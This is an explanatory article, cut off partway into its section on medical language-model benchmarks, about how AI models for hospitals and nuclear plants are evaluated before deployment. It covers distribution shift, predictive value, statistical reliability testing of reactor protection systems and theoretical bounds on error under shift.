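# Benchmarks, stress tests and out-of-distribution evaluation of AI models before use in healthcare and nuclear settings

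## What testing before deployment has to predict

Hospitals and nuclear operators use AI models for work once done by people or conventional software, such as reading scans, warning of patients who may deteriorate, searching plant records and watching sensors for early signs of a fault. These models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can tell from a model's design how it will act on a new case. Before the model is deployed and people begin to rely on it, someone has to predict its behaviour from tests run elsewhere, such as on stored patient records, on examination questions or in a reactor simulator. The accuracy of that prediction depends mainly on how closely the test cases resemble the cases in use.

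### The training distribution and the held-out score

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 records from one hospital to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records are a sample from the larger population of patients this hospital admits, with the tests its doctors tend to order and the illnesses common in its district. That population, together with the frequency of each kind of case in it, is the training distribution. It is written P(x, y), where x is the inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory values) and y is the outcome the model should predict (sepsis or no sepsis).

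Before training, the developer sets aside some of the records, often about a fifth, as a held-out test set, and later scores the finished model on them. This guards against memorisation, since a model that had only stored the answers to its training cases would do perfectly on those cases and badly on the held-out ones. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, adds a further category, production data, for whatever the system processes once it is in operation. Performance on production data is what matters, but those data do not exist yet when the model is tested.

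A held-out score estimates a model's accuracy on new cases from the training distribution, with a margin of error that can be calculated. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases, its estimated accuracy is 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under one percentage point. The true figure for that distribution then probably lies between 88 and 92 percent. Classical theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that this cannot hold in real practice. A larger test set narrows the margin of error for the hospital that supplied the data, but provides no information about the model's accuracy at a new hospital.

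Reliability engineers describe the conditions of use with an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will meet and the probability of each. Overall accuracy is the average of the system's accuracy in each situation, weighted by these probabilities. A held-out test measures accuracy only in situations that the training data contained, and weights them by their frequencies in that data. Suppose that 80 percent of the patients at a second hospital resemble those at the first, and that the model keeps its 90 percent accuracy on them. If the other 20 percent are unlike any patients in the training data, the model's accuracy on them could be anything from zero to 100 percent, so its overall accuracy could be anything from 72 to 92 percent. If the two populations are unrelated, even this range no longer holds, and test-time performance "can be arbitrarily poor" (*Causality matters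 in medical imaging*, 2020).

Time alone can make the population a model is used on differ from the one it was tested on. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed four models for predicting death in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland between 2016 and 2018. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training and then slowly declined. Ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data in turn after training it on the rest, was of limited use for predicting how well they would hold up over time. This is to be expected, because each held-out tenth comes from the same period as the records used for training.

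### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift (many medical papers write "dataset shift") is any difference between the training distribution, P, and the distribution of the data a model receives in use, Q. It helps to know which part of the distribution has changed.

In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcome stays as it was:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x).

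Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, when the diagnostic logic is the same for both groups. In imaging, a common cause is a different make of scanner or a different acquisition protocol, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). In a reactor, a model might estimate the distribution of power through the core from detector readings and control-rod positions, after training only on data from full-power operation. During start-up, it would receive combinations of rod positions and temperatures that were absent from those data. The physics is the same, but the model only approximates it, and no training data constrain the approximation under these conditions.

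A label shift, also called a prevalence shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x|y) = Q(x|y).

A medical example of label shift is a disease classifier that a developer trained in ordinary times and a hospital uses during an outbreak. In reactor models, label shift is almost built in by the way the training data is made. The developer of a fault classifier might simulate, say, equal numbers of pump failures, pipe breaks and normal runs to give the model enough of each to learn from, but a working plant runs normally nearly all the time.

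The third possibility, concept shift, is a change in what the inputs mean:

P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x).

Concept shift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. New clinical guidelines can cause it by attaching a different diagnosis to the same findings. COVID-19 did something similar to models that forecast hospital occupancy. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) describes how admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients while people with milder illness stayed away. In a nuclear plant, deposits can build up in the feedwater flow meter and make it read high. The same reading then corresponds to a lower true flow, so a model that calculates reactor power from it goes wrong although every input looks ordinary. Concept shift is therefore the hardest of the three shifts to catch, because detecting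 it requires cases with known outcomes, whereas comparing old and new inputs can reveal a covariate shift.

Real shifts rarely fit one category exactly. Under a label shift, for instance, the probability of disease given the same symptoms also changes, because the disease has become more or less common. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) drops the requirement that P(y|x) stay fixed under covariate shift, because a change in an unmeasured factor can shift both the inputs and the outcome. The terminology also varies. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), which most of the other literature calls concept shift, so the formula identifies a shift more reliably than the name does.

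The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A hospital can correct for a label shift with a simple adjustment to the model's output, but if the real cause was a new scanner, the same adjustment may drastically worsen the risk estimates. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) gives this danger as the reason for building a tool that tells the causes apart.

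### What each kind of test changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model gets the same tasks, a benchmark is good for ranking models. Testers can rank ten chest X-ray classifiers on the same 5,000 films, but the ranking may not hold for other films.

In a stress test, the tester keeps the model fixed and deliberately changes its input, usually in a way that should not change the right answer. The tester might rotate X-ray films, blur them, or cover the marker that shows which machine took them. If the answers change when the marker is covered, the model was relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For a reactor fault detector, the tester might add noise to one sensor or freeze its reading.

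An out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation tests a model on cases from outside the population it was trained on, such as films from a hospital that supplied no training data or data from a reactor at a power level outside the training range. Medical researchers call it external validation when the data come from a site or period not used to build the model. Nobody designs the differences in such data, so they include changes that no tester would have thought to introduce. But when performance falls, the cause is often hard to isolate. The categories can overlap. For example, a benchmark made up of another hospital's films is also an OOD evaluation.

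The term "out-of-distribution" also applies to single cases. Guan and colleagues use it for an input that lies far from anything in the training data, which can occur even in a hospital whose patients as a group resemble those in the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) found that models for comparing intensive care units and models for predicting falls both made worse predictions for such patients. Existing methods for flagging unfamiliar patients caught the obvious ones but performed poorly on subtle shifts, which staff are also least likely to notice.

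### Measures of accuracy

Most medical tests of AI report some of the following quantities. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) runs the other way and is the share of flagged patients who are in fact ill, which is what a doctor facing an alert wants to know. PPV depends on the prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the disease:

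PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a model with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity and apply it to 1,000 patients in two places.

| | Where 20% are ill | Where 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All flagged | 260 | 116 |
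| Positive predictive value | 180/260, about 69% | 18/116, about 16% |

The model is the same in both columns. Only the share of patients who are ill differs, which makes this a pure label shift, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from more than two in three to one in six. The change doesn't show up in accuracy, because the model is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients in both places. Where 2 percent are ill, a program that never raised an alert would be 98 percent accurate.

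The same arithmetic gives a worse result for reactor faults. A component might develop one fault in ten years. If a monitor checks it every hour, catches 90 percent of faults and gives a false alarm on one check in a thousand, it would raise about 88 false alarms over those ten years and an expected 0.9 true ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the chosen threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of patients who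 are ill, so a pure label shift does not change it. A model with a high AUC at one hospital can therefore still raise many false alerts at another.

AUC also ignores the size of the scores. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every risk estimate would be wrong. When a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the patients it gives a risk of 0.8 go on to have the event. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, which may underpredict the risk at a hospital where 20 percent do. If the shift is a pure label shift, each patient's odds should rise by the ratio of the two hospitals' prior odds, (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A patient whom the model puts at 30 percent has odds of 0.43, which become 0.96, a risk of about 49 percent. A doctor who relied on the model's estimate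 and treated only patients above 40 percent would not treat this patient. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which calibration decayed even though the models still ranked patients well.

### What the models do now

More AI products are authorised for reading medical images than for any other medical use. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology devices made up 77.5 percent of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. The count includes new versions of older products, and an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device.

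*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 71 percent of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients. Four in five got models from the company that supplies their record system, so the typical model was developed outside the hospital that uses it, and some shift between the development data and the hospital's own data is normal. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 82 percent said they had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, and 71 percent said they had evaluated most or all. These figures are self-reported by the half of hospitals that responded, and they do not measure how thorough the evaluations were.

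Language models, which generate text in reply to a question, have spread quickly among doctors. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI of any kind in their practice, up from 38 percent in 2023. Many ask for clinical advice. A researcher examining 90 million queries to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, said that 60 percent of searches concern clinical decisions, according to an NBC News report reposted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* (2026). Hospitals are adopting the technology too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* summarises a survey in which 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI in their record system in 2024. The FDA had apparently authorised no device that uses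 generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Nuclear plants use language models mostly to search documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article reporting that companies had offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US reactors and that most had accepted. The tools help staff find how a plant solved an earlier problem or prepare regulatory paperwork. One tool, NIVA, draws on guidance and technical reports from across the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The tools give their output to staff and have no part in running the reactor.

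Research on other nuclear uses is much broader. Håkansson and Blackett compiled 335 applications from earlier reviews, including 49 in reactor physics, 47 in operation and maintenance, 41 in diagnostics and 23 in thermal hydraulics, the study of how coolant carries heat away. Monitoring models learn what normal sensor readings look like and flag departures from them. Physics models predict quantities such as temperature or power, often as a substitute for a much slower simulation code. These are applications researchers have tried, and many may never have reached a plant.

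### Many errors or few accidents

A large hospital admits tens of thousands of patients a year. If a few percent develop sepsis, there are hundreds of true cases on which to test an alert model, and enough mistakes to count. An evaluator can compare wards, age groups and months, and soon notice a fall in sensitivity. But hospitals differ in patients, equipment and habits, so a count from one does not transfer to the next. Outcomes can also be misleading, because when doctors treat a flagged patient early and the sepsis never develops, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* lists this kind of feedback, in which the model alters the data after deployment, among the causes of shift.

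Reactors produce plenty of data too, but nearly all of it describes normal operation. Håkansson and Blackett stress that equipment failures are infrequent and safety-related events very rare, even in pooled national and international experience. Developers cannot wait for, or deliberately cause, the few hundred accidents needed to measure a model's sensitivity. A long run without failures is also weak evidence of safety when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Developers therefore turn to simulation. One earlier review stated the data source for 76 nuclear applications, and 67 percent of them used simulated data.

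Simulation lets nuclear testers choose which conditions to include, a freedom that hospitals lack. A physics code can produce a thousand pipe breaks of different sizes, each with a known correct answer. But the distribution of simulated data may differ from that of real plant data. Håkansson and Blackett warn of discrepancies between simulated and observed behaviour, and they call for continual checks of simulation models against real plant data. Such checks are easiest for normal operation, where there are many measurements, and hardest for severe accidents, where the simulation's results would matter most. If the code leaves out the noise of an ageing sensor, a fault detector can pass every simulated accident and still fail on the real signal. Testing the detector on held-out data from the same code would not reveal this problem.

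## How much a run of successful tests can prove

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down when one of them leaves its safe range. It may go years without having to act. Engineers call each occasion when it must act a demand, and they measure its reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when needed. Because real demands are rare, they simulate thousands and check that the system responds correctly each time. The method for calculating a pfd from a run of successes comes from work on conventional software, but it does not depend on how a system works inside, so it also applies to a neural network if its assumptions hold.

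### The number of tests a claim requires

Suppose a system has a pfd of p and each test is an independent, randomly chosen demand. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If its pfd is 1 in 1,000, it will pass 100 tests in a row about 90 percent of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that a system is any better than that. It will pass 4,603 in a row only 1 percent of the time. To claim with confidence C that the pfd is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with a pfd of exactly p would rarely get through it:

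(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed pfd | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Provided every test in the run succeeds, cutting the claimed maximum failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more.

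The 99 percent confidence figure means that the procedure will pass a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 or worse at most 1 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a particular system meets the claim, which also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the test. The procedure can also reject good systems. A system with a true pfd of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests.

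After engineers repair a fault found in testing, someone must decide how long the next run should be. If they repeat the original test after every repair, even a poor system will eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, propose a rule that counts an early failure as evidence against the reliability of the whole system. It initially assumes that all values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) are equally likely. To support a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence, a failure on the first demand requires a next run of 6,634 demands without failure, and a failure on the 1,000th requires 5,635. If the first failure comes on demand 4,602, just before the end of the original run, another 2,033 successes are enough. The rule ignores the chance that the repair introduces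 a new fault. This omission matters more for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input, while a programmer's repair may change only a few lines of code.

Most medical models make enough errors that evaluators can count them instead of relying on a failure-free run. The formula matters when a hospital wants to rely on a model alone. For example, it might let a model clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist if the model misses no more than one in 1,000 patients with disease. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the model would have to catch all of 2,995 confirmed cases. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, the hospital would need about 150,000 X-rays to find that many cases.

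### Sizewell B and later nuclear testing

The best-known use of the method was at Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s with a computer-based primary protection system. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the original requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler secondary system built without software. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and on static analysis, which examines the program code without running it.

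The statistical test of Sizewell B's primary system came after licensing. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the system received 5,000 simulated demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the results supported the claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands with high confidence. By the formula, 5,000 successes give 99.3 percent confidence in that claim. Littlewood and Wright describe a test of the same size on a reactor they do not name. The utility volunteered for that test, and all sides agreed beforehand that its simulator could produce demands representative of real ones, but Bishop and Povyakalo count the Sizewell B test as part of a programme that the regulator required.

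Weaker claims need far fewer tests. At Dungeness B, an older British plant, the operator EDF Energy replaced an obsolete data processing system and wanted to show that the more critical parts of the new software had a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 100. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports at least 98 percent confidence in that claim after 395 tests without a failure, slightly more than the 390 the formula requires.

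The number of tests was disputed for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in Somerset. EDF and AREVA, the companies behind its reactor design, proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and offered to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as research. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expected 50,000, according to its *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*. The difference mattered because the claimed pfd was 1 in 10,000, which 5,000 successes would support with only 39 percent confidence. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report written before construction, proposes 50,000 tests on the final software release. A 2017 plan repeats the figure, according to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of the influence of its own research. By June 2024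 the protection system had reached version 2, and ONR (2024) judged the preparations for its functional tests to be appropriate. Functional tests check each function against its specification and do not estimate the pfd.

Statistical tests also find faults that other checks have missed. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a detector that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. EDF's testers fed it more than 3,000 randomly varied signals of about a minute each. The detector missed some changes just beyond the alarm limit because an undocumented feature rounded its time interval down to a multiple of five seconds. The team changed the settings, and the detector passed every test in a fresh set. Another project, on relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, involved a claim of only 1 in 100, but it cost £50,000 to £70,000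 and took about two years, partly because of pandemic delays.

### When the tests do not match real use

The formula depends on three main assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from the international safety standard IEC 61508. The tests must follow the operational profile, so that each kind of demand is as common in testing as in use. The result of one test must not affect the next, and the testers must notice every failure.

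Reactor protection comes close to meeting the last two assumptions. Operators normally reset the system after a shutdown, so it starts each demand from the same state, and the correct response to a simulated accident is nearly always to shut down. The third assumption is harder to meet in medical AI. A radiologist who checks a model's reading of a film may miss the same small tumour that the model missed, and the tester would then record a success.

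Some engineers reject the whole approach for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the formula wrongly assumes a program has the same chance of success on every run. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then fail on 29 February 2020. In another example, a counter inside the program overflows on run 65,536 after working perfectly on every earlier run. Bishop and colleagues accept that software fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, but they argue that when those circumstances will arise is random and should be described with probability. On this view, the leap-year program was never tested on its operational profile, because that profile includes 29 February. Daniels and Tudor also make a more damaging practical point,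 that nobody can be sure of having listed everything in the environment that affects a program. An image classifier with fixed weights at least keeps no memory between films, whereas a language model that carries a conversation forward may give a hundredth answer that depends on its first.

A gap in the profile limits what any number of tests can show. Suppose that 1 percent of real demands are of a kind the testers never simulated. The tests provide no information about these demands, so the system might fail all of them. After 4,603 successes on the other kinds, the upper limit on the pfd at 99 percent confidence is

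0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percent, eleven times the 1 in 1,000 that the run seemed to establish. Ten times as many tests would lower it to 1.01 percent, and no number of tests could bring it below 1 percent. A hospital that tested a model on 100,000 adults would be in this position if one patient in a hundred was a child.

More often, testers have covered every kind of demand but in the wrong proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo work out how much this can matter. Divide the demands into classes, and let nᵢ be the number of successful tests in class i and pᵢ the share of real demands that belong to it. The system's pfd is the average of its failure probabilities in the separate classes, weighted by pᵢ. The test results limit these probabilities only jointly, because a high one in a single class is compatible with a clean run if that class had few tests. Bishop and Povyakalo look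 for the combination that makes the overall pfd as high as possible without making the clean run too improbable. In the worst case, all the remaining risk sits in the class with the most real demands per test. This gives

pfd ≤ (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/(1 − C)).

If each class is as common in the tests as in use, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same in every class and the result agrees closely with the original formula. If the most underrepresented class is S times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises by a factor of S. The approximation overstates the limit, which is the safe direction, and the error is largest when that class had only a few tests.

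In the worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its probability of failure on demand (pfd), at 95 percent confidence. One class is so rare that it received only 6 of the tests, or 0.2 percent. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of real demands, the limit rises to 5.1 percent by the formula, or to 4.0 percent by an exact calculation, about forty times the original. Running 300 extra tests in the rare class would lower the limit under the changed profile to 0.22 percent. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes would guarantee the original 1 in 1,000, as long as no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points.

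The same reasoning applies to the relay tests that Kuball describes. EDF's testers gave each of four protection functions a quarter of the weight. They seem to have chosen these weights more for convenience than from measurements of how often each function is needed. If every real demand fell on one function, S would be 4, and a claim of 1 in 100 would become 1 in 25.

To use the bound, a tester needs a list of classes and must assume that the demands within each class are the same in testing and in use. Reactor engineers already have such a list, because their safety analyses enumerate the events that could start an accident, but nobody has one for chest X-rays. A class would have to specify the disease, the scanner, the patient's age and anything else that affects the model's answer, and most of the resulting classes would contain no test images.

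### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that some requirements are too strict for any feasible test to verify. Their main example was the computers that control airliners, which must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years of flying.

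In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

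Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to test whether fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement could shorten testing. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent with one bug removed to 0.08 percent with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

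Littlewood and Strigini also derive a simple rule for a system that has run without failure. If the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that a system with t₀ hours of perfect running will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

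This problem is less severe for reactor protection, because its reliability requirement concerns rare demands rather than continuous hours of operation. A simulator can present more demands in weeks than a plant would meet in its lifetime. Butler and Finelli acknowledge a similar exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. They calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so real cases are less favourable.

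### Evidence from outside the test

One response to these arguments is that engineers also judge a system by who built it, by what method, and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can treat this knowledge as a prior belief, which the test results then update. Littlewood and Strigini, who favour Bayesian methods, show that this helps little when requirements are very strict. If testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has even odds of running a million hours without failure, they must in effect believe this before they start. A good record in earlier projects cannot justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

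Bishop and colleagues examine what a plant's risk analysis can do with a belief of this kind. Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a pfd is below 1 in 1,000 but will say nothing more precise. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent of belief falls on a system that always fails. If x is the doubt and y the claimed pfd, the probability of failure on the next demand can then be as high as

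x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 ≈ 0.011.

This is again 1.1 percent, for much the same reason as with the untested demands. Claiming a lower pfd with the same confidence barely reduces it, since 99 percent confidence in 1 in 100,000 still allows a failure probability of just over 1 percent. The expert has to reduce the doubt as well as the claimed pfd. Bishop and colleagues find the method very demanding until the expert can add evidence of extensive failure-free operation to the initial belief.

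Designers can also combine several systems, for example by having three teams write separate versions of a program and taking the majority vote. The combined system then fails only when at least two versions fail together. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. This solves the problem only if the failures are independent, which itself needs testing. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two diagnostic models trained on the same hospital's records have an additional reason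 to fail together, because neither has learned from the patients missing from those records.

Testing is a poor way to rule out joint failures between redundant versions of a system. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer might then assume the versions fail independently and calculate a system failure rate of 3 failures per 100 million hours. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

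A mathematical proof avoids sampling because it covers every input that the specification describes. The proof may contain an error, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make this rarer. More fundamentally, a proof relies on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real plant. Learned models often lack such a description. A developer might prove that a small change in one laboratory value never reverses a sepsis alert. But proving that the alert catches every patient with sepsis would require a formula that defines sepsis in terms of the recorded values, and a developer who had that formula would not need to train a model.

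Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that improvements in computing power since 1993 have made much longer simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. Running more tests does not reduce those doubts. They also reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

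In Britain, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It highly recommends statistical testing, but says the case for the software should rest mainly on other evidence, such as the quality of its development and independent checks of the code. Where the most important safety functions need more than one system and one of them uses a computer, another should work without one. Meeting stricter targets for the whole plant then depends on defence in depth. Littlewood and Strigini give the overall requirement for protection at Sizewell B as 1 in 10 million. A primary system at 1 in 1,000 and a secondary one at 1 in 10,000 would meet it if their failures were independent, which is more plausible for a computer and hard-wired circuits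 than for two programs.

### A bound for learned models

A neural network with fixed weights can take the same 4,603 tests as any other program. For most medical models, however, nobody can divide the cases into classes and say how common each will be at the next hospital. Machine-learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, which compares the two populations of inputs as a whole. The best-known version is in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues. For a model h that sorts cases into two categories, with training distribution P and distribution in use Q, it states that

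error of h on Q ≤ error of h on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the model's error rate on the training distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The second term, ½ d(P, Q), measures how much the inputs from P and Q differ, relative to a family of models such as all networks with the same architecture. Any two models in the family disagree with each other at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q. The term is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair can produce. If the new hospital's scans resemble the old ones, every pair disagrees about equally often in both places and the term is close to zero. A developer can estimate it before the model goes into use, because the estimate requires scans from the new hospital but no diagnoses.

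The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single model in the family can achieve. It is small if one model could do well on both.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model whose errors on P and Q add up to λ. Whenever h is wrong on a case from Q, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement on P. They can disagree on a case from P only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. Combining these steps gives the bound. For example, if h has an error of 5 percent on P, ½ d(P, Q) is 10 percent and λ is 2 percent, then h is wrong on at most 17 percent of cases in use.

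Of the three terms, λ is the only one a developer cannot measure before deployment, because measuring it requires correct answers for cases from Q. If the new hospital has old records with known outcomes, the developer can measure the model's error on them directly and does not need the bound. Without such records, the developer has to assume that λ is small. Under a concept shift, such as when deposits make a reactor's flow meter read high, λ may be large while d stays near zero. If the shift reverses every correct answer, λ equals 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100 percent.

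For reactor accidents there are hardly any real inputs from Q, so an estimate of the distance d(P, Q) compares one set of simulated data with another. For a large neural network, the family of models is so varied that if the old and new inputs differ in any consistent way, such as the make of scanner, some pair of models will agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The term ½ d(P, Q) is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing even if the model would work well.

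The bound also depends on the particular model only through its error on P. Two networks with the same architecture and held-out score therefore get the same guarantee, even if only one relies on a shortcut.

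## Benchmarks of medical language models

A hospital cannot list everything its staff and patients might type into a language model, whereas reactor engineers can list the events that might start an accident. Developers test medical language models mainly on benchmarks. Since 2017 the benchmark tasks have moved from examination questions to conversations, then to other kinds of hospital work, and recently to work inside simulated medical record systems. Models that pass the examinations easily still fail many of the newer tasks.

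### Examination questions

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, was the standard test for several years. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a few answers, so a program can mark thousands in minutes. In 2024 Google's Med-Gemini got 91.1 percent right, 4.6 points more than the company's previous best. Google Research's *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* reports that clinicians inspected the questions and found 7.4 percent unfit for evaluation because they lacked key information or had several plausible readings. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score 92.6 percent. Any gain beyond that reflects luck or agreement with a doubtful answer key. MedQA had become saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

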